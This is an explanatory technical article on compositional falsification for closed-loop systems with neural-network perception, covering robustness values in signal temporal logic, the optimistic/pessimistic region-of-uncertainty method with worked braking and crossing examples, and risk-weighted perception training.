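# Compositional falsification: finding the perception errors that make a closed-loop system unsafe

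## What falsification is and why perception makes it hard

Compositional falsification is a method for testing machines, such as cars and aircraft, that rely on a trained neural network to perceive their surroundings. It tests whether a mistake by the network can make the whole machine fail. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) introduced the method in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* and tried it on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when it detects an obstacle ahead.

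The system consists of a camera, a network that labels each image as containing an obstacle or not, a controller that works the brakes, and the car itself, with its engine and transmission. The controller sets the brakes according to the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. Braking slows the car, so the camera takes its next image from a different place than it would have otherwise. Engineers call this a closed loop because perception informs the controller, and the controller's actions change what the camera records next.

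A perception error is any difference between the perception module's output and the true state of the world, such as a missed car, a phantom car, or a car in the wrong position. In a closed loop, the effect of an error depends on when it happens and how long it lasts. Suppose the network misses an obstacle in one image and detects it in the next, a tenth of a second later. The car brakes slightly late but still stops in time. If the network misses the same obstacle for two seconds at 60 km/h, the car travels 33 metres without braking, which may be the entire distance to the obstacle.

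### Safety as a number

A search for failures needs an exact statement of what counts as one. Such a statement is a specification, and the usual language for writing it is signal temporal logic, a formal notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. For the braking car one short formula is enough:

G[0,T] (dist(t) > 0)

Here dist(t) is the distance to the obstacle at time t, and G stands for "globally", or always. The formula means that the distance is above zero at every moment from 0 to T. Other operators stand for "eventually", "until", "and" and "not", and an engineer can nest them to write requirements such as "whenever an obstacle is closer than 20 metres, the brakes come on within half a second".

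The formula is ordinarily either true or false of a run. This is a poor guide for a search, because the formula is "true" both of a run that misses the obstacle by 3 centimetres and of one that misses it by 30 metres. Signal temporal logic therefore has a second reading that assigns each run a number, called the robustness value. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules. The value of a simple condition such as dist(t) > 0 is the margin by which it holds, which here is the distance. "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Eventually" takes the largest value over the time window, and "always" takes the smallest. The result is positive if the run met the specification and negative if it violated it, and its size shows by how much.

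Two invented runs, with the distance to a car ahead measured once a second, show the calculation:

| | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early braking | 30 m | 18 m | 9 m | 4 m | 7 m | 4 |
| Late braking | 30 m | 16 m | 5 m | −2 m | 1 m | −2 |

In the first run the car ahead pulls away in the last second, but the value is the minimum over the run, so it is 4, not 7. In the second run the two cars overlap at the third second. The distance can fall below zero because a simple simulator doesn't model the impact and lets one car pass through the other. The run still counts as a crash even though the distance is positive again at the end. The verdict also depends on the specification. If the car must always stay more than 5 metres away, the margin at each moment is the distance minus 5, and the first run fails too, with a value of −1.

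### Searching for a failure

Falsification is the search for a single run, however unlikely, that breaks the specification. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish it from the harder tasks of finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure.

It finds one by treating the robustness value as a quantity to minimise. The program picks a starting state and a set of inputs, simulates the run, computes the robustness value, and uses the result to choose what to try next. In symbols, it looks for

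min over (x₀, u) of ρ(φ, M(x₀, u))

where M is the simulator, x₀ the starting state, u the inputs over time, φ the specification and ρ the robustness value. As soon as ρ drops below zero the search is over, and the pair (x₀, u) is a counterexample that an engineer can replay. Because the definition of ρ nests minimums inside maximums, its graph has kinks and many separate valleys, and most falsifiers use search methods that do without derivatives.

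Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate this with a standard test problem, a simulated car with automatic transmission whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each run has seven throttle settings and three brake settings, so the search has ten dimensions. Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards gives a top speed of about 119.6 in those 20 seconds and a robustness value of +0.42. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, but the run still meets the requirement. Full throttle throughout gives a robustness value of −0.21, so that run is a counterexample.

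*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly competition, in which eight tools competed on this and similar problems and none came out ahead overall. ARIsTEO and FlexiFal fit a fast approximate model to the simulations so far, search that model, and check the promising inputs on the real simulator. Ψ-TaLiRo uses Bayesian optimisation, which keeps a statistical estimate of the robustness value across the whole input space and samples where a low value looks likely. ForeSee runs a tree search over the parts of the formula, FalCAuN learns a finite-state machine that imitates the system, and CRLFal trains a reinforcement learning agent to cause failures. ATheNA combines the robustness value with a score that an engineer writes by hand, and GLLMPro prompts a large language model for the next input.

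A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that a system meets its specification. Khandait and colleagues report an example with a speed limit of 120 and a fixed input format. Random sampling found no violation in ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations each, while GLLMPro found one with its first simulation in all ten of its trials. A language model can use the words "throttle" and "speed" to guess which inputs to try, whereas a numerical optimiser has no information about the system before its first sample.

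### The size of image space

Ten dimensions are already enough to make random sampling ineffective, and a camera adds far more. Dreossi and colleagues consider colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, with three colour channels per pixel and 256 levels per channel. Each image therefore consists of 1,800,000 values, and the number of possible images is 256 to the power 1,800,000, which has about 4.3 million digits. A run of a few seconds contains dozens of images.

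Without the images, the braking example's input space is tiny. A run then depends only on the car's initial speed and its initial distance from a stationary obstacle, which in the experiment range from 0 to 40 miles per hour and from 0 to 60 metres. A grid with steps of one mile per hour and one metre covers these ranges in 2,501 runs.

Nearly all of the image space is also useless. Randomly chosen pixels look like television static, which no camera on a road will record. A falsifier that varied pixels freely could well find static that the network labels "no obstacle", but nobody could say whether that label was wrong, because the picture shows no road or car.

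### Why testing the network alone is not enough

Developers routinely avoid this problem by testing the network by itself, without the car, on a large set of labelled images, which takes much less computation. Researchers have also built many methods for causing errors in networks, such as changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. But an error on an image does not necessarily lead to a crash.

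Part of the difficulty is that "correct perception" has no agreed definition, which Dreossi and colleagues point to as an especially awkward obstacle to formal analysis. Any test has to specify how much of a car must be visible before the network has to report it, and how far off the reported position may be. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, match each detection to a real object if their centres lie within 2 metres of each other. As they note, a car that the network places 2.1 metres from its true position then counts as missed, though the driving software might cope with the error well. The problem mostly goes away for the whole vehicle, because people can agree on whether the car hit something even if they disagree about what a network should report for a blurred image at dusk.

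Accuracy also counts errors without regard to their consequences. In Kaul and colleagues' example, missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. For three detectors on two public sets of driving data, they estimated how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each error. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their chosen thresholds for a critical error. Even the remaining share probably overstates the danger, because their collision check ignores lanes. In one of the data sets, about 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical were not in the vehicle's path. These estimates come from recorded data, with no controller reacting to the errors, and Kaul and colleagues say that such scores are no substitute for closed-loop testing.

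A detector can also score well on accuracy while making the one error that causes a crash. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, describe a car approaching an intersection while its detector, a statistical model of a sensor, misses a single vehicle, which comes from the left and hits the car. Over the 28 frames before the collision, the F1 score, a common measure that penalizes both missed and phantom objects, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Their own safety score, which weights each object by how soon and how badly it could collide with the car, drops from 0.74 to 0.04. They add that accuracy and safety go together in most scenarios, so accuracy is still of some use as a guide, but it is misleading in the rare cases that a search for crashes is meant to find.

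Knowing how often the network fails is also not enough, because the same failure rate affects safety differently in different places. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) compares perception failures on the open road with equally probable failures at intersections. Failures on the open road reduced safety more for a fast car, while failures at intersections reduced it more for a slow car.

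Even perfect perception scores would not show that a system is safe. Some recent driving systems use a single large model that takes in camera images, reasons about them in words and outputs a path for the car. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes a failure in which such a model has evidence of a hazard and could respond safely, but the evidence has too little influence on the path it outputs. The model would still pass a test that only checked whether it had detected the hazard.

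### Splitting the search in two

So the specification applies to the whole car, which is too large to search. Dreossi and colleagues therefore divided the search, separating the images, which make it difficult, from everything else. They presented the idea at a formal methods conference in 2017 and extended it in a 2019 journal version, which added a second simulated car that has to brake for cows.

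The method has three steps. First, a falsifier tests the car with its network replaced by a stand-in that is always right, then by one that is always wrong. Only speed and distance vary, and the falsifier identifies the region of uncertainty, the starting conditions that are safe with perfect perception but unsafe with failed perception. Second, a separate program tests the real network without the car, searching for images that match those conditions and that the network gets wrong. Third, the network is put back in the car, and the complete closed loop is simulated with these errors to see whether any of them breaks the specification. If one does, it is a counterexample for the real system. If none does, the programs revise the region and repeat the steps until they find a failure or run out of computing time.

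## First step: run the system with perfect perception and with failed perception

The first step uses two altered copies of the simulated system. In the first, M+, the controller receives the ground truth, which is the true state of the simulated world. In the second, M−, it always receives a wrong answer. Dreossi and colleagues call these the optimistic and pessimistic versions. Neither needs images, because a short program can compute the right or wrong answer from the simulated state.

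If the car is safe from a starting point with both perfect perception (M+) and failed perception (M−), its perception presumably makes no difference there, so testing the network on images of that situation would waste effort. The region of uncertainty therefore contains only starting points that are safe under M+ and unsafe under M−.

### The algorithm line by line

Dreossi and colleagues write the method as a short program. It takes the full model M and a specification φ and goes through these steps:

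1. Split M into M+ and the network.
2. Find U+, the set of inputs from which M+ meets the specification. An input can be a starting condition or a signal that varies during the run.
3. Build M− from M in the same way.
4. Find U−, the set of inputs from which M− meets the specification.
5. Subtract one set from the other to get the region of uncertainty, U+ \ U−.
6. Search for images that belong to the region and that the network gets wrong.
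7. Run a falsifier on the full model M, using only the inputs that go with those images.
8. Return the failures from step 7, together with every input that failed under M+.

Steps 2 and 4 need the whole border between safe and unsafe inputs, while an ordinary falsifier only has to find one failure. Dreossi and colleagues approximate the border by simulating many sample points and marking each as safe or unsafe. The robustness value is close to zero near the border, so it can help decide where to add samples. Sampling can still miss a small pocket of failures between two safe points, and that error carries over into the subtraction.

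With both sets in hand, every starting point falls into one of four groups:

| Under M+ | Under M− | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Region of uncertainty: test the network here |
| Safe | Safe | Set aside |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Report as a failure that needs no perception error |
| Unsafe | Safe | Report, and investigate why wrong answers helped |

The last group should be empty. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia later restated the method in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018), where they say only that they expect U+ to contain U−. An engineer can check this without extra work because the program already computes both sets.

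The eight steps describe a single pass, which the method repeats with a revised region if step 7 finds no failure.

### A braking example in numbers

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle. Its speed v is between 0 and 30 m/s, its starting distance d is between 0 and 60 m, and its brakes decelerate it at 6 m/s² without delay. A camera can detect the obstacle at any distance, and below 30 m a radar that never fails takes over. (The original braking experiment also switches from camera to radar at 30 m.) The car needs v²/12 metres to stop.

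Under M+ the car brakes immediately, so it is safe when

v²/12 ≤ d

Under M− the camera never reports the obstacle, and the car keeps its speed until the radar takes over. It is safe when

v²/12 ≤ min(d, 30)

However far away it starts, it now has at most 30 m in which to stop, so above √360 = 18.97 m/s it crashes. The region of uncertainty consists of the starts for which v²/12 is more than 30 but no more than d. Three starts show the three possible outcomes:

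| Start | Needs to stop | Under M+ | Under M− | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, 40 m | 18.8 m | Safe | Safe | Set aside |
| 22 m/s, 50 m | 40.3 m | Safe | Hits at 11 m/s | Region of uncertainty |
| 22 m/s, 35 m | 40.3 m | Crash | Crash | Fails without any error |

On a plot of speed against distance, the full range of starts is a rectangle with an area of 30 × 60 = 1,800 units. M+ is safe on 1,073 of them and M− on 949. The region of uncertainty is the difference:

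∫ from 30 to 60 of (√(12d) − √360) dd ≈ 125

The region takes up 7% of the rectangle. That percentage depends on where the engineer draws the rectangle, and would be 21% if the starting distance could be as much as 120 m. It doesn't measure how much of real driving falls in the region.

From a start inside the region, the car crashes if the camera fails for the whole run, but a shorter failure may do no harm. At 20 m/s from 60 m, the car has 26.7 m to spare, so it can fail to detect the obstacle for 1.3 seconds and still stop in time. At 26 m/s from the same distance, that margin is only 0.14 seconds. The subtraction treats these two starts alike, so other researchers have developed graded versions of the region.

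### Leaving out M−

Dreossi and colleagues note that the method also works without steps 3 to 5. The region of uncertainty is then all of U+, so the network search has to cover every start that is safe with perfect perception. In the braking example, this means searching 1,073 units instead of 125, or 60% of the rectangle instead of 7%.

An engineer who knows the design can recover part of the difference without simulating anything. The system doesn't use the camera below 30 m, so the engineer can drop every start closer than that, which leaves 694 units, or 39%. Dreossi and colleagues made the same cut in their experiment before they ran M−.

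The shorter variant costs more in the second step, but it doesn't require anyone to decide what "always wrong" means.

### Starts that fail even with perfect perception

In the braking example, M+ crashes from starts that cover 727 units, or 40%, of the rectangle. The program returns all of these starts as failures, but they can have different causes. A car travelling at 30 m/s with 10 m to go will hit the obstacle no matter how hard it brakes. Suppose instead that the controller used only 4 m/s² of the available 6. From 18 m/s the car would need 40.5 m to stop instead of 27, so a crash from 35 m away would be caused by the controller.

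Control theory offers a way to tell the two apart. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a control invariant set as a set of safe states where some control input at each state keeps the system in the set. A car that starts inside such a set can stay safe indefinitely if its controller picks the right inputs. If the car starts outside the largest such set, no controller can keep it safe, and it is more useful to ask how the car got there. If it starts inside that set but fails under M+, the controller is at fault. When the set is too hard to compute, engineers can get a rough answer by rerunning the system from the same start with an ideal controller, such as one that brakes fully from the first moment.

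Real driving software can fail even with perfect perception. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) connected Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo 3.5, to a simulator. They replaced its perception with a list of surrounding objects that was either accurate or contained added errors. In one test with a pedestrian on the road, the software failed even when the list was accurate, and larger position errors made no difference to safety. They attributed the failure to the driving policy, the part of the software that decides what to do. A search for perception errors in that scenario would have found many, but none would have explained the failure.

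Step 8 also has a gap. Dreossi and colleagues stress that their counterexamples hold for the full model, which includes the real network. But step 8 adds the inputs that fail under M+ to the result without running the full model on them. The real system may be safe on one of these inputs if a network error happens to prevent the failure. It makes sense to replay these inputs in the full simulation before reporting them.

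### What counts as perfect

A simulator has data on every object in the scene, including those that no camera could see. Suppose a parked van hides the stationary obstacle from both camera and radar until the car is 20 m away. The car starts 50 m from the obstacle at 18 m/s and needs 27 m to stop. If M+ reports the hidden obstacle from the start, the car stops easily. Under M−, it crashes, so this starting condition falls in the region of uncertainty, and the next step searches for misclassified images among pictures that mostly show a van. If M+ reports only what is visible, the car crashes under M+ as well. That result is more useful because it shows that the car was going too fast to stop once the obstacle came into view, which no improvement to the network would fix.

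Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a car crossing a one-way street without traffic lights, where five other cars have right of way. A filter on the ground truth removes everything outside the car's field of view and the hidden part of any object partly blocked by another. Piazzoni and colleagues' error models can also leave out all objects in a chosen zone to imitate a blind spot.

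Nascimento and colleagues also leave ordinary sensor noise on in their baseline runs, and they acknowledge that the baseline is not perfect perception. The noise makes repeated runs of the same condition differ, and a small share of the baseline runs ended in a collision. Anyone who builds M+ this way has to run each starting condition several times and decide how many crashes still count as safe.

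Delay matters just as much. Give the braking car half a second between sensing the obstacle and braking, whether it senses it by camera or radar, and two kinds of start change groups:

| Start | Without delay | With a delay of 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, 40 m | Needs 33.3 m: in the region | Needs 43.3 m: fails even under M+ |
| 18 m/s, 50 m | Needs 27 m: safe under both | Needs 36 m: in the region |

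Leaving the delay out of M+ and M− therefore causes two mistakes. The search looks for network errors from the first start, although the car crashes without any, and it skips the second start, although a missed obstacle would cause a crash there. Delays of this size occur in practice and can matter. In Nascimento and colleagues' simulations, delaying the perception output by 0.29 seconds had no clear effect on collisions, but delaying it by 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one.

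The result also depends on where in the software an engineer inserts the ground truth. After detecting objects in each image, driving software usually runs a tracker, which links the detections over time and works out how fast each object is moving. Piazzoni and colleagues tested a scenario in which a pedestrian walked across the road. Detection was perfect in every frame, but the tracker sometimes lost the pedestrian and started again. As the chance of losing track approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it couldn't predict the pedestrian's path and didn't brake. If the engineer inserts the ground truth before the tracker, the crash happens under M+ and looks like a fault in the rest of the system. If the ground truth goes in after the tracker, with correct speeds, M+ is safe and the crash counts as a perception failure.

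Either choice can be right, depending on which component the engineer wants to test. In M+, that component should be "perfect", meaning that it gives the best answer possible from the input it actually receives. Everything else, including delays, blind spots and the tracker, should stay as it is in the real system.

### What counts as always wrong

If a network answers only "obstacle" or "no obstacle", M− gives the one wrong answer. Most perception modules also report positions and speeds, which can be wrong in many ways. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) sorts such errors by direction. When an object is closer than the module reports, the car may fail to brake, much as if it had missed the object. When the object is further away than reported, the car may brake for no reason. With an M− that places every obstacle too close, the car would brake early in every run and look very safe, even though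 every report was wrong. Whoever builds M− has to choose the harmful direction, which can change during a run.

Even a yes-or-no answer from perception can cause trouble when the car makes more than one decision. Suppose a car is waiting at a stop line to cross a road. Crossing takes 4 seconds, and a truck that will not brake is 8 seconds away. The software decides at the start and again after 2 seconds, when the car is in the middle of the road if it has already set off. Each time, perception reports the road as clear or blocked, and the car moves or stops accordingly. The software then makes no more decisions until the truck has passed. The right answer is "clear" both times, because the car can cross before the truck arrives even if it sets off at the second decision.

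| First answer | Second answer | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The car enters and is across after 4 s | Safe |
| Wrong | Wrong | The car waits at the line | Safe |
| Wrong | Right | The car enters late and is across after 6 s | Safe |
| Right | Wrong | The car enters, then stops in the middle for a phantom vehicle | The truck hits it |

The first row is M+ and the second is M−. Both are safe, so the subtraction excludes this starting condition from the region of uncertainty, and the method never tests the network there. Yet a single phantom vehicle at the wrong moment causes a crash. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* describes the region as containing every situation in which a malfunction of the network could make the system fail, but this example shows that the region can miss some of them.

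The check for starts that are unsafe under M+ and safe under M− doesn't catch the problem, because here the start is safe under both. A stricter specification would catch it, such as one that also requires the car to get across within 10 seconds. Waiting at the line would then violate the specification, and the start would return to the region. But it would return because the car was slow, and so would every start that leads to a harmless wait at a junction.

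### The condition that makes the subtraction safe

The subtraction is sound if errors can only make things worse. To state this exactly, write the errors of a run as a pattern e with one entry per decision, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Write e ≤ e′ if every error in e also occurs in e′. The monotonicity condition is:

for every start x and all patterns e ≤ e′, if the run (x, e′) is safe, then the run (x, e) is safe

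Under this condition, removing an error never turns a safe run into a crash. M− is the pattern of all ones, which contains every other pattern. So a start that is safe under M− is safe under every pattern, including whatever errors the real network makes, and setting it aside misses no crashes. The crossing breaks the condition because the pattern (1, 1) is safe, but removing its first error gives (0, 1), which is not.

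The subtraction works under a weaker condition than the full one. Any start that is safe under constant error must also be safe under every other pattern of errors. The difference matters in braking, where removing an error can cause a crash. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) uses a simplified controller that takes one image a second and brakes at 10 m/s² within 11 m of the obstacle but only at 3 m/s² further away. Suppose the car starts at 9 m/s, 29 m from the obstacle. If it detects the obstacle only in the third image, it is then 11 m away, brakes hard and stops 2 m short. If it detects the obstacle only in the first and third images, it slows a little after the first, is still 14 m away at the third, brakes lightly again and hits the obstacle at 3 m/s. The car also crashes if it never detects the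 obstacle, so this start stays in the region of uncertainty and the method doesn't overlook it.

Cleaveland and colleagues study a related assumption about states, which they call monotonic safety. For braking, the assumption is that starting further away or more slowly never lowers the chance of staying safe. This supports the condition on errors, because a missed obstacle leaves the car closer and faster than a detected one would. They show that the assumption can fail. In one example, the chance of detection rises as the car gets closer, and a car at 11 m/s is safer starting from 13 m than from 14 m. The outcome depends on the first image, because a miss there leaves too little room to stop, and the chance of detection in that image is 35% from 13 m and 30% from 14 m. In their experiments, the assumption held for most states, and calculations that relied on it still didn't overestimate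 safety. This is some reassurance for braking, though they were estimating crash probabilities, not searching for individual failures.

Crossings give more reason for doubt. In Nascimento and colleagues' simulations, errors that lasted the whole run raised the odds of a collision to 3.86 times the baseline, and intermittent errors raised them to 2.34 times. This fits the idea that constant failure is worse. The true gap is probably larger, because the program decided at random, once at the start of each "permanent" run, whether to switch the error on, with a probability between 1% and 50%, so many of those runs had no added error. However, errors in which perception missed or imagined the third crossing car lowered the odds to 0.24 times the baseline, so some errors appear to have prevented collisions. Widening a blind strip from 50 to 60 degrees also didn't raise the odds, although the estimates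 are too imprecise to rank the two widths. All these figures are averages over many runs, and a condition that holds on average can still fail for a particular start.

Other models assume the condition holds. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* assumes that the driving policy fails at least as often after a perception failure as after a correct and timely detection. This is a reasonable guess about most traffic, but a model that assumes it can never produce a case like the crossing.

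### What to do when the condition may fail

One remedy is to run several versions of M−, each with its own pattern of errors. One version could always be wrong, another could be wrong only once the car has entered the junction, and a third could detect every hazard two seconds late. A start is set aside only if it is safe under all of them:

region = U+ \ (U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₖ)

Each extra pattern can only enlarge the region, and each requires another full round of simulations. A run with 20 decisions has 2²⁰ patterns, or more than a million, so engineers can't try them all and have to choose patterns from knowledge of the traffic situation. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives a format for this, which pairs a traffic situation with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. In the paper's example, a car is waiting to turn left, and its perception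 misses an oncoming vehicle, or misjudges that vehicle's position or speed, for long enough that the software starts the turn.

A falsifier can also search for the error pattern itself. The engineer adds two numbers to the search, when the error begins and how long it lasts, and the falsifier varies them along with speed and distance. In the crossing example, it only has to try an error that begins after the first decision. Timing is worth including because in Piazzoni and colleagues' tests of one car following another, the length of the longest gap in detection affected safety much more than the share of frames with a detection. Above about 75% detection, a higher share made no further difference. However, two numbers describe only one unbroken stretch of errors. The braking car that detected the obstacle in the first and third images crashed because of two separate stretches, which take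 four numbers to describe.

A more cautious remedy lets perception return any answer from a chosen set at every step, rather than follow a fixed pattern. Miao and colleagues call these sets perception contracts. For each true state x, the contract M(x) must contain every output that the real perception module might give. From every state in the control invariant set, each output in M(x) must also lead the controller to keep the system in the invariant set. Because this second condition covers every output at every step, it covers every pattern, including perception that is right at first and then wrong. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath likewise verify autonomous systems by replacing the vision network with a worst-case or probabilistic stand-in.

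The first test is the weak point because engineers have to estimate the set from data. Miao and colleagues used contracts to correct perception errors while a simulated car was driving. The correction made 33 of 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and they attribute the other 12 to sets that didn't cover the module's real behaviour. Larger sets are more likely to cover it, but they also make more starts fail the second test because of errors the network never makes.

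*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) models a braking system whose perception is between perfect and failed. It uses data to estimate a range for the probability of detection in each part of the state space, then computes the lowest and highest probabilities of staying safe that those ranges allow. The true probability of staying safe lies between these bounds with a confidence level that the engineer sets beforehand. To get a region of uncertainty, the engineer still has to decide how low the lower bound may fall.

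The simplest remedy is to leave out M− and search the whole of U+. This keeps every start that is safe with perfect perception, whatever the pattern of errors, but in the braking example it makes the region more than eight times as large. The search can still miss a failure even when its start is in the region. At the crossing, the error that matters occurs in an image taken from the middle of the road, so a network search that generates only views from the stop line will not find it.

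## Grading states and errors by the risk they add

A state is either in the region of uncertainty or outside it, with no measure of how risky it is. In the braking example, the region includes both a start that leaves more than a second to spare and one that leaves almost none. An engineer who can test only a few images would want to know which start should get more of them. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) replaced the yes-or-no answer with a number for how much a perception error in a given state adds to the danger. They borrowed the idea of analysing controller and perception separately from Dreossi and colleagues, but used it to train safer networks rather than to search for crashes.

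### Errors as actions

A Markov decision process is a standard model of a sequence of decisions. At each step an agent in some state takes an action, and the state and action together determine the cost and the probabilities of the next state. Normally the controller chooses the action. Corso and colleagues hold the controller fixed and treat the perception error as the action. In state s, perception reports s + ε, the controller g responds to that report, and the system moves to state s′ with probability

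T(s′ | s, g(s + ε))

The model replaces the perception network with an error model, which gives the probability of each error in each state, so it contains no images. Engineers can fit the error model to an existing network or base it on what they know about the sensor.

Let C(s, ε) be the total future cost of a run that begins in state s with error ε and then makes errors at the rates in the error model. This cost is random, and its average would be the obvious summary. But the error model is only an approximation, so Corso and colleagues use a more cautious summary, the conditional value at risk. It is the average cost over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average, at α = 0.9 it is the average of the worst tenth, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst case. The risk function is

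ρ(s, ε) = CVaR_α[C(s, ε)]

A program computes it backwards, from the last step of a run, where the cost is known, to the first. The weight of a state is then the most that an error there can add:

w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

To compute weights for the braking example, suppose the camera takes one image a second and misses the obstacle in 20% of images, independently each time. After each image, the car brakes for one second if the camera detected the obstacle and otherwise keeps its speed. Within 30 m of the obstacle, the radar always applies the brakes. If a crash counts as 1 and a safe stop as 0, the risk at α = 0 is the probability of a crash.

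| Start | Result of the first step | Risk if detected now | Risk if missed now | Weight at α = 0 | Weight at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, 40 m | Set aside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 m/s, 60 m | Region of uncertainty | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 20 m/s, 40 m | Region of uncertainty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 26 m/s, 60 m | Region of uncertainty | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 22 m/s, 35 m | Fails without any error | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

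If a car travelling at 20 m/s misses the obstacle at 60 m, it gets one more chance to detect it at 40 m and brake in time. A miss at 40 m leaves no further chance, so the weight there is five times as large.

The car at 22 m/s and 35 m from the obstacle crashes whether or not the camera detects the obstacle. Its risk is as high as it can be, but its weight is zero because detection doesn't change the risk. If risk were measured by impact speed instead, detection would reduce that speed from 11 to 8 m/s, and the state would have a weight of about 3.

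The "no error" term ρ(s, 0) assumes a correct answer now and the usual errors later. In the start at 26 m/s and 60 m, if the camera detects the obstacle, the car slows to 20 m/s and is 37 m away when the camera takes the next image. A miss there still leads to a crash, so the risk is 0.2 even without an error now. With the perfect-perception model M+, the risk would be zero. Because ρ(s, 0) includes later errors, a worse detector can lower the weight of a state. If the camera missed 60% of obstacles, the weight here would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, because a crash would be more likely even after a correct answer now.

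The same effect explains the zero in the last column. At α = 0.9, the calculation uses only the worst tenth of runs, and from this start those runs crash whether or not the camera detects the obstacle now. Corso and colleagues suspect that this kind of pessimism made their results worse at very high α.

Weights also help with the road crossing that the subtraction of M− got wrong, where a phantom vehicle makes the car stop in front of a truck. The weight at the stop line is zero, because an error there only makes the car wait. The weight in the middle of the road is 1, because a correct answer there is safe and an error causes a crash. The calculation covers every state that a run can reach, not just the starting points, and it doesn't assume that more errors are always worse.

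### Results for a pendulum and an aircraft

Corso and colleagues first tested the weights on a simulated pendulum that a controller has to keep upright. A small network estimates the pendulum's angle and speed from pairs of camera images, and a run fails if the pendulum leans more than 45 degrees. They trained the network on only 50 examples, either spread evenly over the possible states or drawn more often from states with high weights. They repeated the training five times and tested each network on 100 runs of up to 500 steps. With evenly spread examples, the mean time to failure was 152 steps, with a standard error of 89. With weighted examples and the best of five values of α, it was 500 steps, the maximum, in all five trials. The other four values gave means between 273 and 438 steps, still better than 152, though results varied a great deal between trials.

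The second test involved an aircraft that uses a camera to detect other aircraft and then climbs or descends to avoid them. Corso and colleagues counted only missed aircraft as errors, because they assumed that false alarms don't affect the risk of collision. States with just enough time left to avoid a collision get the highest weights. They trained each detector on 10,000 simulated images and tested it on 1,000 encounters, all of which would end in a near-collision (within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally) if the aircraft took no action. Training on weighted data reduced near-collisions by 33%.

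They also added the risk function to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

new loss = old loss + λ ρ(s, ŝ − s)

Here ŝ is the estimated state, and λ sets how much the risk counts. The loss penalises errors according to their direction as well as their size. If the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side, an estimate of 0.4 still makes the controller push it back, while an estimate of 0 produces no push. Together, the weighted data and the new loss reduced the aircraft's near-collisions by 37%. Corso and colleagues trained only three detectors with each method, so the difference between 33% and 37% could be due to chance.

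The detectors hardly improved by ordinary measures. On evenly spread test images, the share of aircraft they found rose from 38% to 39%, and precision, the share of detections that were correct, stayed at about 78%. So the weighted detectors prevented a third of the near-collisions by making their mistakes in less dangerous places. These results are from small simulated problems in 2022. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) later pursued the same aim in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*. They turned written safety rules into scores and used them as rewards to fine-tune perception models, which also made their simulated systems safer than the baseline.

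Corso and colleagues assume that the chance of an error depends on the current state, not on earlier errors. This is often false, because glare or anything else that hides an obstacle in one image usually hides it in the next. Suppose the camera in the braking example still misses 20% of obstacles overall, but 80% of misses are followed by another. From 20 m/s and 60 m, the risk after a miss is 0.8, not 0.2. The assumption also excludes perception systems that combine images over time, as most trackers do. An engineer could add the previous error to the state, but each addition enlarges the table of states, and the method already depends on the state having few dimensions.

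### Measuring the change in the plan

A car in traffic has too many surrounding objects for such a table. Many researchers instead compare what the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, does with the true objects and with the detected ones. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on recorded driving to predict the probability of each future position of the car. Their score, PKL, adds up the difference between its two predictions over the next few seconds:

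PKL = Σ over t of D_KL(p(xₜ | true objects) ‖ p(xₜ | detected objects))

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. PKL is zero if the detections are perfect. A phantom car directly ahead raises the score a lot, while one in a nearby car park barely changes it. When Philion and colleagues showed people scenes on which PKL and standard metrics disagreed, people sided with PKL 79% of the time.

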